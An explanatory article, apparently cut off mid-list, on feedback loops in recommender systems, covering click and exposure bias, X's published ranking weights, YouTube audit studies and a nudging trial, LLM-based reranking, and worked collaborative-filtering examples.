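# Feedback loops between recommendation, clicks and re-exposure

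## What a recommendation feedback loop is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Video sites, news apps, online shops and music services all use them. The system records how people respond to what it shows them and uses those records to choose what to show next, which creates a feedback loop. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, define the loop similarly, as a cycle in which people's choices supply the data that train the recommender and the recommender's output influences people's later choices.

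A reader might open a news site and find ten stories on the front page, two about football and two about an election. She clicks one football story and ignores the rest. The site logs the ten stories, their positions and the click. When she comes back in the evening, the software scores the available stories again with the football click in her record, and the new page has three football stories and one about the election. She can click only on the stories shown. The site logs her evening clicks too and uses them to choose the next day's page.

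An *exposure* occurs when the system shows a user an item, whether or not the user looks at it. A *click* is a recorded choice of a displayed item. Watching, liking and sharing are different acts, and platforms often predict each of them separately. *Re-exposure* is what the system shows the user after taking earlier clicks into account. Despite the name, no item has to appear twice, so a page of entirely new stories can count. Clicks are an imperfect record of taste, because people click more on items near the top of a list regardless of content (position bias) and cannot click on items the system never showed them (exposure bias).

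The software uses other users' records as well as her own. *Collaborative filtering* means recommending to one user what users with similar records have chosen. If many people who clicked the football story also clicked a piece on stadium finance, the finance piece moves up her page, even though she has never opened a business story. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023), which describes Pinterest's home feed, states the method's underlying assumption that a user will prefer what similar users prefer. The recommender contains a model, a large set of numbers used to turn facts about a user and an item into a predicted chance of a click. *Retraining* means adjusting those numbers to fit newly logged behaviour.

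### The loop in two steps

The cycle is easier to reason about when written as two linked steps. Let $e_{i,t}$ stand for what person $i$ is exposed to at stage $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ for what that person clicks. Either can be a list of items or, more conveniently, a set of shares: 20% football, 20% election, and so on. Then, leaving out chance,

$$c_{i,t} = f(e_{i,t}, \tau_i)$$

$$e_{i,t+1} = g_t(c_{i,t}, c_{-i,t})$$

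The top line is the click step. Clicks depend on what is on the page and on the person's tastes, $\tau_i$. The bottom line is the exposure step. The next page depends on the person's own clicks, on everybody else's clicks, $c_{-i,t}$, and on the ranking rule $g_t$ that turns clicks into a page. (Real systems use a longer history than one stage. The single $t$ is shorthand.)

A loop needs both steps. If an editor lays out one front page for all readers and never looks at the click figures, the exposure step is missing, because clicks don't affect what readers are shown next. There is then no loop, even if the front page strongly influences what people read.

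Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, estimated a version of this pair of equations from the records of automated YouTube accounts. One equation relates the share of each political issue in an account's clicks to its share in exposures one stage earlier. The other relates exposures to clicks one stage earlier. In both, they enter the account's own record separately from the records of three sets of other accounts. This splits $c_{-i,t}$ into parts and makes it possible to test whose clicks best predict what an account sees later. Such an equation can only show prediction by itself, because similar accounts may drift the same way for reasons unrelated to each other's clicks.

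The two steps leave out the items people find without a recommender. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues includes these through an adoption rate, $\eta$. A simulated user picks from the recommended list with probability $\eta$, and otherwise from items the user already has some way of knowing about. The lower $\eta$ is, the less of a user's record comes from recommendations.

Tastes have no time index here, so the page can change from round to round while the person stays the same. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish between recommendations that change a person's actual interests and those that change only the features the system has on file. In their example, the time someone spends viewing a type of content depends on how much of it the system has offered, so the recorded viewing time can change even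 when the person's interest does not. They treat separately the case in which recommendations determine the data used to retrain the model.

### Fast and slow loops

The distinction between these two paths matters in practice because they run at different speeds. In the fast loop, a click updates the user's profile, and the existing model uses the new profile to rank the next page. In the slow loop, retraining on many users' clicks changes the model itself. In the notation above, the fast loop feeds new clicks into $g_t$, while the slow loop replaces $g_t$ with a different rule. The slow loop can therefore change the pages of people who have clicked nothing since the last update.

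Xia and colleagues described a ranking model at Pinterest that read each user's latest 100 actions in real time, along with a summary of longer-term interests that the company regenerated daily. Engineers also retrained the model from scratch twice a week to keep engagement from falling. In a live test, people initially saved items much more often with a model that used real-time actions than with the older model, but without retraining, engagement with the new model fell over two weeks.

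*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn updates its ranking models daily and builds members' interaction histories in daily increments, so a morning click may not enter a member's history until the next day. The recommender in *Sona Technical Report* (2026) updates much faster. Its real-time profile draws directly on the stream of user events and holds up to 1,000 events per user from the last 72 hours. Its retraining is nearly continuous, with a median of 45 minutes between a user's action and a live model trained on that action.

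Engineers are reducing this delay further. The method in *Memory Layer* (2026) sends newly learned values for part of a model from the training machines to the live system in about 20 seconds, down from about five minutes. Other designs combine updates at several speeds. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes one that makes small local adjustments within the hour, synchronises the full model every hour, and retrains it completely at intervals of days or weeks.

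The names "fast" and "slow" therefore no longer reliably indicate how quickly each loop runs. The loops differ in whether the profile or the model changes. An outside observer who spent an afternoon with one account on Pinterest in 2023 would mostly have seen the fast loop. On a system like Sona's, the same observer would see the effects of both loops mixed together, with no obvious way to tell them apart from the pages alone.

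### Reinforcing and damping feedback

A reinforcing feedback loop amplifies a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up its own sound and the noise grows. A damping loop counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns down the heating in a warm room. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, but Pagan and colleagues point out that other fields use the same words for good and bad outcomes. Because this causes confusion, "reinforcing" and "damping" are safer terms.

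Recommenders can produce both reinforcing and self-correcting feedback loops. In *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, Trilling (2024) describes a self-correcting one, in which a reader clicks on sport, is shown more of it, tires of it and clicks on something else. The click rate for sport then falls, and the system recommends less of it.

Suppose a fifth of the stories on a reader's page are about sport, and she is twice as likely to click a sport story as any other. Sport then gets a third of her clicks. If the site makes each new page match her clicks on the last one exactly, sport's share of the page rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80%, 89% and on towards 100%, even though her tastes don't change. Now suppose the site fills only half of each page according to her clicks, and the other half from a fixed mix that is one-fifth sport. The loop still reinforces, because more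 sport on the page leads to more sport clicks and more sport on the next page, but the share rises from 20% to 27%, 31% and 34%, and levels off at about 37%.

This is why finding a reinforcing loop does not show that it will run away. Pagan and colleagues explain that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems. The reader's page is not a linear system, because its share of sport cannot exceed 100%. Damping does not guarantee stability either. If the reader lost interest in sport suddenly instead of gradually, her pages could swing back and forth between too much sport and too little.

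Trilling notes that extrapolating the usual models of algorithmic narrowing implies that everyone should be fully radicalised within a short time. This has not happened, although the technology has been around for years. He attributes this partly to the damping just described. He also argues that effects level off, since there is a limit to how extreme an attitude can get and the first article on an issue probably moves a reader more than the fiftieth. Friends, editors and events also influence people from outside the loop. He accepts that loops can get out of control, and mentions the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar and the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, both of which researchers have linked to social media. But he argues that we can learn little from such cases about what a typical loop does.

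Platforms sometimes damp the feedback loop deliberately. At Pinterest, Xia and colleagues found that when they trained a model on all of a user's recent actions, its recommendations clustered around whatever the user had just engaged with, which they called a "rabbit hole effect". The variety of interests on people's pages fell by 2% to 3%. To counter this, they hid the latest actions from the model during training, over a random window of up to 24 hours, which reduced the drop to about 1%.

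In some models, the feedback loop pushes a user's interests towards extremes without limit, and the conditions for this are not unusual. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical paper from DeepMind, models tastes that change. In its basic example, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it. The paper proves that interest in an endlessly repeated item goes to plus or minus infinity if each change has a maximum size and if, beyond some level in either direction, the average change keeps pointing outward by more than a fixed amount. Under these assumptions, this happens slowly when a recommender picks items at random and faster when an accurate recommender always shows the user's current favourites. As protection, the paper proposes continually adding new items so that no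 single item has to be shown forever.

The theorem and Trilling's argument do not conflict, because they start from different assumptions about people. The theorem assumes that someone already fascinated by a subject becomes more so with each showing and never gets bored. Mathematics cannot settle whether real users are like this, for which subjects, or for how long.

### From filter bubbles to feedback loops

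Most people first heard of this worry as the "filter bubble". The internet activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase around 2010 and popularised it the following year in a book arguing that personalised filtering would cut people off from information and views outside their existing interests. In the book, Pariser also described a feedback loop, which he called the "you loop" and said could behave "like reverb from an amplifier". But the term "filter bubble" caught on instead, and researchers have argued about its meaning ever since.

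In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) collected some of the competing definitions of "filter bubble". Pariser defined it as "a unique universe of information for each of us". The media scholar Axel Bruns applied the term to groups who choose to communicate among themselves and shut out outsiders, which can happen without an algorithm. Others require the diversity of a user's recommendations to fall over time. Jiang and colleagues use the term to mean only that recommenders serve a limited selection, and in that sense every recommender creates a filter bubble. Researchers' measurements differ as much as the definitions. One team measured how much of people's news browsing went to sites with the opposite political slant, while another averaged the slant of the videos YouTube recommended.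 A person could easily be in a bubble by one measure and outside it by the other.

The essay's proposal is to drop the question of whether bubbles exist and study the loop instead, through three variables: what people engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Each link between them gives a question that an experiment could answer:

1. Does what a user engages with affect what the recommender shows?
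2. Does what the recommender shows affect what the user thinks?
3. Does what the user thinks affect what the user engages with?

The first question is about the exposure step, the second about whether $\tau_i$ changes, and the third about the click step. Stray and colleagues sketch how researchers could investigate these questions on a video site suspected of promoting violent extremism. Researchers would score every video for extremity, use the scores to measure how extreme the viewed and recommended videos are, and survey users on their sympathy for violence. They would then intervene at each link in turn, for instance by adding artificial views of extreme videos to see whether recommendations shift toward them.

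Using the same measures for every link in the loop is difficult, and the existing evidence falls short of it. According to the essay, each link probably exists in some form, with effects that are often small and depend on the setting. But a study of automated accounts that receive more partisan videos and a study of television news that shifts votes do not together demonstrate a loop if they measure partisanship differently.

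One of the essay's conditions is open to dispute. The essay says the phenomenon is of interest only if it changes what people think, because otherwise it is unclear what the problem would be. Tan and colleagues would presumably disagree, since they treat an unequal distribution of political information as a bias whether or not it affects anyone's opinions. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different evidence, since logs of what people saw can establish unequal exposure but not a change of mind.

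The three questions also follow a single user through the loop, so they don't separately account for $c_{-i,t}$. With collaborative filtering, other users' clicks can change a reader's page even when she has clicked nothing new. Trilling suggests that such influences may be tiny for any one person but still produce substantial patterns across a whole platform. An experiment on one user's clicks at a time could miss those patterns.

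## How a person's own clicks change what they are shown next

This section covers the loop people mean when they talk about "training" a feed, assuming for now that nobody else's behaviour changes. The system records a person's clicks in their history and uses that history to choose the next page. Each step, starting with the click itself, can lose or distort information about what the person wanted.

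### What a click records

Because people can click only on what they are shown, missing clicks are hard to interpret. Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, point out that many methods assume that users don't like the items they didn't click, although on a large service they never saw many of them. Their model has one variable for whether the user saw an item and another for whether she clicked it. A click proves that she saw the item, so the model only has to estimate, for each unclicked item, how likely it is that she saw it and passed or that she never saw it.

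Write $\mu$ for the chance that she came across the item, and $q$ for the chance that she clicks it if she does. Then

$$P(\text{saw it} \mid \text{no click}) = \frac{\mu(1-q)}{\mu(1-q) + (1-\mu)}$$

(This formula is a simplification of the original, which has a normal density in place of $1-q$.) Suppose $\mu$, the prior chance that she saw the item, is 50%. If she would click the item 80% of the time when she sees it, the missing click lowers the chance that she saw it to 17%. If she would click it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 49%. The model therefore gives little weight to missing clicks on things she would probably have liked. Software without such a correction counts those missing clicks as dislike, shows her fewer items of that kind, and then collects even less evidence about them.

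A platform that logs its own pages knows what it displayed, but not what the user noticed, and that depends on position. A common way to model position bias splits the chance of a click in two:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{noticed at this position}) \times P(\text{click once noticed})$$

A reader might be equally likely to click two stories, choosing each 20% of the time when she notices it. If she notices the top story on 90% of visits and the tenth on 30%, she clicks the top one on 18% of visits and the tenth on 6%. A site that ignores position would mistake this threefold difference for a preference. If it then moves stories similar to the top one up the page, they get the same advantage, and her click history continues to reflect an order that may have been arbitrary. The site can recover the 20% by dividing each click rate by the chance that she notices the story, but it first has to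 estimate that chance, for instance by shuffling the order on a small share of pages.

Clicks can mislead even when position has no effect. Angry and delighted replies, for example, are both logged simply as replies. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feed of the social network X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises their finding as the algorithm wrongly treating outrage as interest.

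### From history to score on X

X (2026) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so the next steps are unusually well documented. When a user opens the feed, the software fetches her recent actions, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, some from recent posts by those accounts and others from a search across the whole site. For the search, one neural network condenses her history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software retrieves the posts that match most closely. Her history therefore helps determine which posts are considered, before any are ranked.

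Filters remove, among other things, posts she has already seen, so re-exposure on X normally means new posts. A transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, then takes her history and predicts how likely she is to respond to each candidate in various ways. X's May 2026 documentation lists fifteen responses, including liking, replying, clicking, dwelling on the post and pressing "not interested". JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the code X released in August, puts the number at about sixty. The score is a weighted sum:

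$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k)$$

The model learns from logged behaviour which actions tend to follow which histories. X removed all hand-written features from the system, and the process has no rule that a click on football should bring more football.

The August release added the weights X uses in production. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports them, and the main ones are these:

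| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. People soon divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct this. The predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the score.

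This example uses invented probabilities to show how a user's history changes the score of a post about cycling. The model predicts a 10% chance that she will click on the post, 4% that she will like it and 0.5% that she will reply, and a viewing time of eight seconds. JOPR gives the weight on viewing time as 0.004 per second. The score is then 0.040 + 0.020 + 0.025 + 0.032, or 0.117. After she has opened several other cycling posts, the predictions for a similar post might be 15%, 6%, 0.8% and twelve seconds, which raises the score by about half, to 0.178. But if the predicted chance of her pressing "not interested" also rises from zero to 0.1%, the score falls by 0.043, which cancels about 70% of the gain.

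Several adjustments made after the scores are summed weaken the loop. According to JOPR, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps about 44%, and later ones keep at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A later step spreads similar posts apart, and another can move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, whether or not the user's history favours it.

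The code also limits how fast the feed can respond. X stores a user's scored candidates for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes within that time, so a like may have no visible effect until the stored scores expire. The model's input about the user combines recent actions with a longer-lasting learned representation, so changing one's behaviour for an afternoon changes only part of that input.

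Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the user saw the post in the home feed. If someone opens a post from a link in a group chat and reports it, the report doesn't have the same effect. This protects the ranking against organised reporting, but it also means that the system learns only from negative reactions to posts it selected itself.

Published weights soon go out of date. When Twitter, as X was then called, first released its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* observed that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated the file once. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to predict viewing time and completed reading more accurately. If those predictions get more weight, users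 will shape their feeds more through behaviour they don't think of as a choice, such as pausing on a post, which is much harder to avoid than liking one.

### What YouTube does with a watch history

YouTube has no comparable public release. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* groups the system's inputs, whose weights vary over time, into personal factors (demographics, history and preferences), video performance (engagement and satisfaction) and outside factors such as seasonality. This description is too general to predict what a given click will do, so researchers have to give accounts different histories and compare the recommendations.

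Comparing ordinary users' histories with their recommendations is not enough to show how clicks change what people are shown. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that recommendations also influence what people click. If a cycling fan's page is full of cycling, the fan's clicks may have filled it, or the fan may have become interested in cycling because of the page.

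Sock-puppet accounts avoid this problem because they follow a script and have no tastes. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers gave such accounts histories with different political leanings, and the recommendations leaned the same way, though not entirely. For accounts with a very left-wing history, 16.2% of top recommendations were right-wing or very right-wing. For accounts with a very right-wing history, 8.3% were left-wing or very left-wing.

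Dolan (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, reports on research that found YouTube moved users away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. The figures above might suggest that right-wing viewers find it harder to move away from right-wing videos. Both results can be true, because the figures describe the mix of videos on a page, while the research measured how quickly that mix changes.

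### Changing people's histories behind their backs

Scripted accounts, or sock puppets, can show how an account's history changes its recommendations, but measuring how people respond to those recommendations requires real users. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) studied both in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, developing their method on sock puppets and then running a randomised trial with real users.

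The first part of the study used 8,600 sock puppets, which replayed the watch histories of 215 American adults (median length 51 videos) and then played extra news videos in a background tab. These videos came from 39 outlets that Ad Fontes Media, a rating company, had scored as reliable and not strongly partisan. When the extra videos equalled 10% of the history, the share of news among the recommendations rose to 1.86 times its earlier level. It rose to 2.38 times at 20% and 3.64 times at 50%. With no extra videos it was 0.94 times, so replaying the history alone doesn't explain the rise. Five times as many extra videos produced about three times the increase, which suggests diminishing returns.

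The trial ran from November 2022 to January 2023. The survey company YouGov recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users, who installed a browser extension for four weeks. In the first and fourth weeks, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. In the second and third weeks, it treated three randomly assigned groups differently. For one group, it played a news video out of sight every ten minutes while the browser was open. For another, it displayed a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a button leading to YouTube's news section. For the control group, it changed nothing.

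The average shares of news, in percent, were as follows:

| Group | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background news videos | 7.9 | 16.4 | 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Banner | 8.9 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Control | 8.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

In the fourth week, with the background videos switched off, news made up 19.0% of the first group's recommendations and 8.7% of what its members watched. The effect was modest in absolute terms. During the treatment weeks, the group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, from a starting level of roughly 0.4. In the fourth week, the difference was a quarter of a video per day.

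The increase in watching is suspiciously large, given that the recommended share only doubled. Counting background plays as watched videos would inflate the figure, and the main text of the paper doesn't specify whether they were counted. They probably weren't, because a background video played every ten minutes, and if the extension had counted these, most people would have gained far more than one video a day.

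Attrition is another possible weakness, because the analysis covers only 1,188 of the 2,142 recruits. The others watched too few videos or removed the extension early. If the background videos had driven away people who dislike news, those who stayed would have made the treatment look more effective than it was. But Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between either treatment group and the control group in how many people uninstalled the extension or stopped using YouTube. More than half of those who removed it early did so in the first week, before the treatments started.

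The banner had no detectable effect, although changing the list did. Only 12.7% of the people who saw the banner clicked the button. One reason may be that participants already thought news was important. Before the trial, they rated the importance of following news and politics at 4.05 out of 5 on average, even though they mostly watched other things.

The response was also narrow. The background videos did not lead people to see or watch more political videos from outside news channels, such as those by commentators and influencers. Nor did people simply take what came. Yu and colleagues scored the political slant of videos on a scale where negative numbers are left-wing and positive numbers right-wing. In the first week, the videos YouTube recommended to conservatives averaged 0.25, while those they chose to watch averaged 0.56. The balanced background videos moved recommendations towards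 the centre, and viewing followed part of the way, but people went on choosing videos closer to their own side than the average recommendation. (Their political attitudes did not measurably change.)

### The two halves of the loop, in numbers

Yu and colleagues also estimated how strongly recommendations and viewing affect each other from one day to the next. A 1% increase in the share of news among recommendations led to 0.16% more news watched, while a 1% increase in news watched led to 0.02% more news recommended. They conclude that the effect of recommendations on viewing is the stronger of the two.

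The variables are shares, so the estimates are in percentage points. If news rises from 8% to 9% of someone's recommendations, the first estimate implies that it rises from, say, 4.50% to 4.66% of what she watches.

Multiplying the two estimates gives the strength of one full pass through the loop, 0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032. (A pass probably takes two days, because both estimates seem to use a one-day lag.) Suppose something raises the recommended share of news by ten points. Watching rises by 1.6 points, which adds 0.032 points to later recommendations, and these add 0.005 points to watching. The feedback is reinforcing, but it adds only about a third of one percent to the original increase. By these estimates, the loop would hardly be worth studying, and any disturbance would disappear within days.

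Yet the recommended share of news was still at 19% in the week after the treatment. Yu and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to the feedback loop, but the timing fits poorly. Watching fell by more than half when the background videos stopped. If watching had been holding recommendations up, they should have fallen too. Instead they were slightly above their average for the treatment weeks. (That average includes the first days, when the share was presumably still climbing.)

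A more likely explanation is that the background videos were still in users' watch histories, since the paper doesn't describe removing them. YouTube would have kept treating these users as recent heavy news viewers, whatever they were watching now. An analysis with a one-day lag misses this because it measures how one day's viewing affects the next day's page, and one day is a small part of a long history.

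The regressions do leave room for such a memory, since they control for the previous day's values. Write $r_t$ for the share of news in recommendations on day $t$ and $w_t$ for its share in watching. Leaving out constants and the other control variables, the estimates amount to

$$r_{t+1} = a\,r_t + 0.02\,w_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = 0.16\,r_t + b\,w_t$$

Here $a$ is the part of today's recommendations that carries over to tomorrow regardless of what the person watches today. It will be high if the site draws on a long history, because the histories behind two consecutive pages are then nearly the same. The main text doesn't give $a$ and $b$, so this example uses $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.3$. A rise in recommended news would then still be at 49% of its original size after a week, compared with 48% if the loop were cut by setting the 0.02 to zero. In this example, almost all of the persistence comes from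 the stored history rather than from people responding to what they see.

The same example casts doubt on the claim that recommendations matter more than watching. If someone watched one point more news every day, the recommended share would eventually rise by 0.02/(1 − 0.9), or 0.20 points. If the recommended share stayed one point higher, watching would eventually rise by 0.16/(1 − 0.3), or 0.23 points. The daily effects differ by a factor of eight, but the long-run effects are nearly equal. The long-run comparison depends on the values of $a$ and $b$, so the daily effects alone don't show whether recommendations matter more.

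Measurement noise also affects the two halves differently. The extension recorded about 52 recommendations for every video watched, so a day's watched share is based on only a handful of videos and is noisier than its recommended share. Random noise in a predictor pushes its estimated effect towards zero. The 0.02 estimate uses watched share as the predictor, so it is probably too low.

These effects may not be causal. The background videos were assigned at random, but the regressions control for the assignment, so they rely on day-to-day changes within each group. A big news event could lead people to watch more news that day and YouTube to recommend more of it the next day, without either causing the other. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects one quantity and can affect the other only through the first. Yu and colleagues report that an instrumental-variable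 version of the analysis gave similar results.

Random assignment would be a good instrument for estimating how recommendations affect what people watch. People didn't see the background videos, so these could affect what people watched only by changing recommendations. It would not work for estimating how people's choices affect recommendations, because the background videos entered the history and changed recommendations directly, regardless of what the person chose to watch. Estimating the 0.02 convincingly requires another source of variation.

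The trial's averages don't match the daily estimates well either. Between the first week and the treatment weeks, recommended news rose by 8.5 points and watched news by 14.2. That is 1.7 points of watching for each point of recommendations, about ten times the daily estimate of 0.16. Between the first week and the fourth, recommended news rose by 11.1 points and watched news by 4.2, a ratio of 0.4. Something other than the recommended share must have changed in the last week. Yu and colleagues note that for most participants that week was at Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and people may be less inclined to watch it. They also checked whether YouTube had moved news further down the page, which would have made position bias a possible cause, and found no significant difference in placement.

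### How long a history lasts

If stored history explains the persistence, it matters how quickly YouTube stops relying on old viewing. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) measured this with automated accounts that replayed the viewing of real, strongly partisan users and then switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside a playing video lost their partisan lean after roughly 30 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was, while the homepage changed more gradually.

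This fits the trial. Its participants watched fewer than 100 videos each over the four weeks, or about 24 a week on average. Many would not have reached 30 in the week after the background videos stopped, so even the faster part of the system would not have had time to adjust. The comparison is loose, since YouTube may treat political slant and an appetite for news differently. A simple, direct test would be to delete the background videos from the histories of half the group at the end of the third week. If their news recommendations dropped straight away while the other half's stayed high, the cause would be the stored history. If both halves' stayed high, Yu and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible.

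Counting in videos instead of days also makes sense for users who want to change their own feeds. Someone who watches 40 videos a day could replace the recent part of their watch history in an evening, while an occasional viewer would keep getting recommendations based on an old interest for weeks.

### Recommenders built on language models

X's ranking model already has a language model's architecture. X ported the transformer code from Grok-1, a language model released by its sister company xAI, and adapted it to predict a user's actions. The exact relationship between the feed and Grok has confused outsiders. This was one reason Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring clarity. Sharing an architecture with Grok doesn't mean that a chatbot reads a user's history and forms an opinion about it.

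In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave language models written summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube had recommended next, and asked the models to reorder the recommendations. The histories came from American adults whose browsing the media company Nielsen recorded in 2021 and 2022. The test used 9,848 short stretches of viewing by 97 people, chosen because at least half of the videos were about politics or society.

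A conventional recommender represents a video mainly by the behaviour of the people who watched it. A language model can also process the video's argument and tone, so the same click can provide more information about the viewer. For example, a history of ten videos attacking one party's immigration policy indicates which side the viewer favours as well as their interest in the subject.

When the models were told only to personalise, their reranked lists were closer in subject to what the person had been watching, and to what they watched next, than YouTube's own order. The lists also covered a narrower range of political views. With two of the three models, people whose histories already included conspiratorial or extreme videos got more of them near the top. The third model, which refuses most openly partisan requests, did not do this under the same instructions. Ghasemian and colleagues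 suggest that its built-in safeguards explain the difference. If so, the choice of model affects how a person's history changes their feed, even when the prompt stays the same.

The label "conspiratorial or extreme" is rough. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on which videos deserved it, and 62% of the automatically flagged videos were problematic by the final human judgement. Since the same labels applied to every ranking, such errors are more likely to obscure differences between rankings than to create them, though they could create differences if one model favoured videos that the labeller tended to get wrong.

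When the prompt also told the models to broaden the range of topics and views and to move conspiratorial or extreme material down, such material became much less prominent with all three. The resulting lists were less relevant than the purely personalised ones but still more relevant than YouTube's order. The relevance comparison is slightly unfair to YouTube, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what its ranking is meant to achieve.

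The experiment covers only a single step, in which a language model turns a person's history into a page. It doesn't show what would happen over many rounds, because the people in the data had finished watching years earlier and nobody clicked on a reranked list. In a running system, the narrower page would limit what a person could click next, and those clicks would make up the next ten-video history.

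Ghasemian and colleagues also varied the topic and the political side of the videos in a watch history separately to test how each affected the models' recommendations. On abortion and immigration, the recommendations mostly matched the topic, so a person who had watched videos from one side could still be shown videos from the other. On elections, where the topic was a weaker signal, they mostly matched the side.

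## How other people's clicks change what a person is shown

Someone can stay off a site for a week and come back to a different page, even if the site has published nothing new. Other people kept clicking, and a recommender that draws on their records will score the same items differently. In the notation used earlier, $c_{-i,t}$ has changed while $c_{i,t}$ has not. The crudest such system is a list of the most popular items, which counts everybody's clicks equally. Collaborative filtering gives more weight to clicks by people whose records resemble the user's own.

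### A worked example

Three people use a video site. A has clicked videos 1 and 2, B has clicked 1, 2 and 3, and C has clicked 1 and 4. The site can recommend one more video to A, who has not clicked 3 or 4.

The site first needs a measure of how alike two records are. *Cosine similarity* divides the number of videos that both people clicked by the square root of the product of the numbers that each clicked:

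$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

The similarity between two people is 0 if they have no clicks in common and 1 if their records are identical. A and B share two videos, so their similarity is 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. A and C share one, so theirs is 1/√(2 × 2), or 0.50. The site then scores each video by adding up the similarities to A of everyone who clicked it. Only B has clicked video 3 and only C has clicked video 4, so video 3 has the higher score.

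Now B clicks video 4.

| | Before B's click | After B's click |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of A and B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Similarity of A and C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score of video 3 for A | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Score of video 4 for A | 0.50 | 1.21 |

A's top recommendation is now video 4, although she has clicked nothing new. B's click on video 4 added B's support to it. The click also made B's record longer without adding anything A had clicked, so the similarity between A and B fell, and this lowered video 3's score.

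A person who shares no clicks with A has a similarity of zero to her, so that person's clicks don't affect her page. A's own clicks determine who those people are. If A had clicked video 4 at the start, her similarity to C would have risen from 0.50 to 0.82, and her similarity to B would have fallen from 0.82 to 0.67. C's later clicks would then have counted for more on her page than B's. The effects of a person's own clicks and other people's clicks therefore don't simply add up, because her own clicks partly determine how much other people's count.

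### Neighbours, vectors and communities

The example uses user-based filtering, which *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines as recommending what the most similar users have consumed. Item-based filtering recommends the items most similar to those the user has already consumed, and two videos can count as similar if many of the same people clicked both. For the same three people, item-based filtering with cosine similarity between videos scores video 3 at 1.28 and video 4 at 0.58. After B's click, video 4 rises to 1.32 while video 3 stays at 1.28, so A's recommendation changes here too, though by a small margin.

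Comparing every record with every other is slow on a large service, and two people with similar tastes may have no clicks in common. Learned vectors, or *embeddings*, help with both problems. Each user and each item gets a list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers until users' lists match those of the items they clicked. The neural search at X works this way and measures a match by the dot product, multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results.

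Suppose a user's vector is (0.9, 0.1) and a post's is (0.2, 0.8), which gives a match of 0.26. If people with similar vectors to hers then like the post, training might move the post's vector to (0.6, 0.6), and the match would rise to 0.60. Real vectors are much longer, and even the miniature model that X released for demonstration uses 256 numbers. In the three-person example, anyone with the records could trace the change on A's page to B, but this is much harder with learned vectors because training blends the behaviour of a huge number of people into the same values.

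A third approach sorts users into communities and scores an item by who in each community has engaged with it. Twitter built a well-documented system of this kind, which Satuluri, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *SimClusters*. A help page, X's *Communities Recommendations*, explains the steps:

1. The software takes the 20 million most-followed accounts and compares their audiences. Two accounts are similar if many of the same people follow both.
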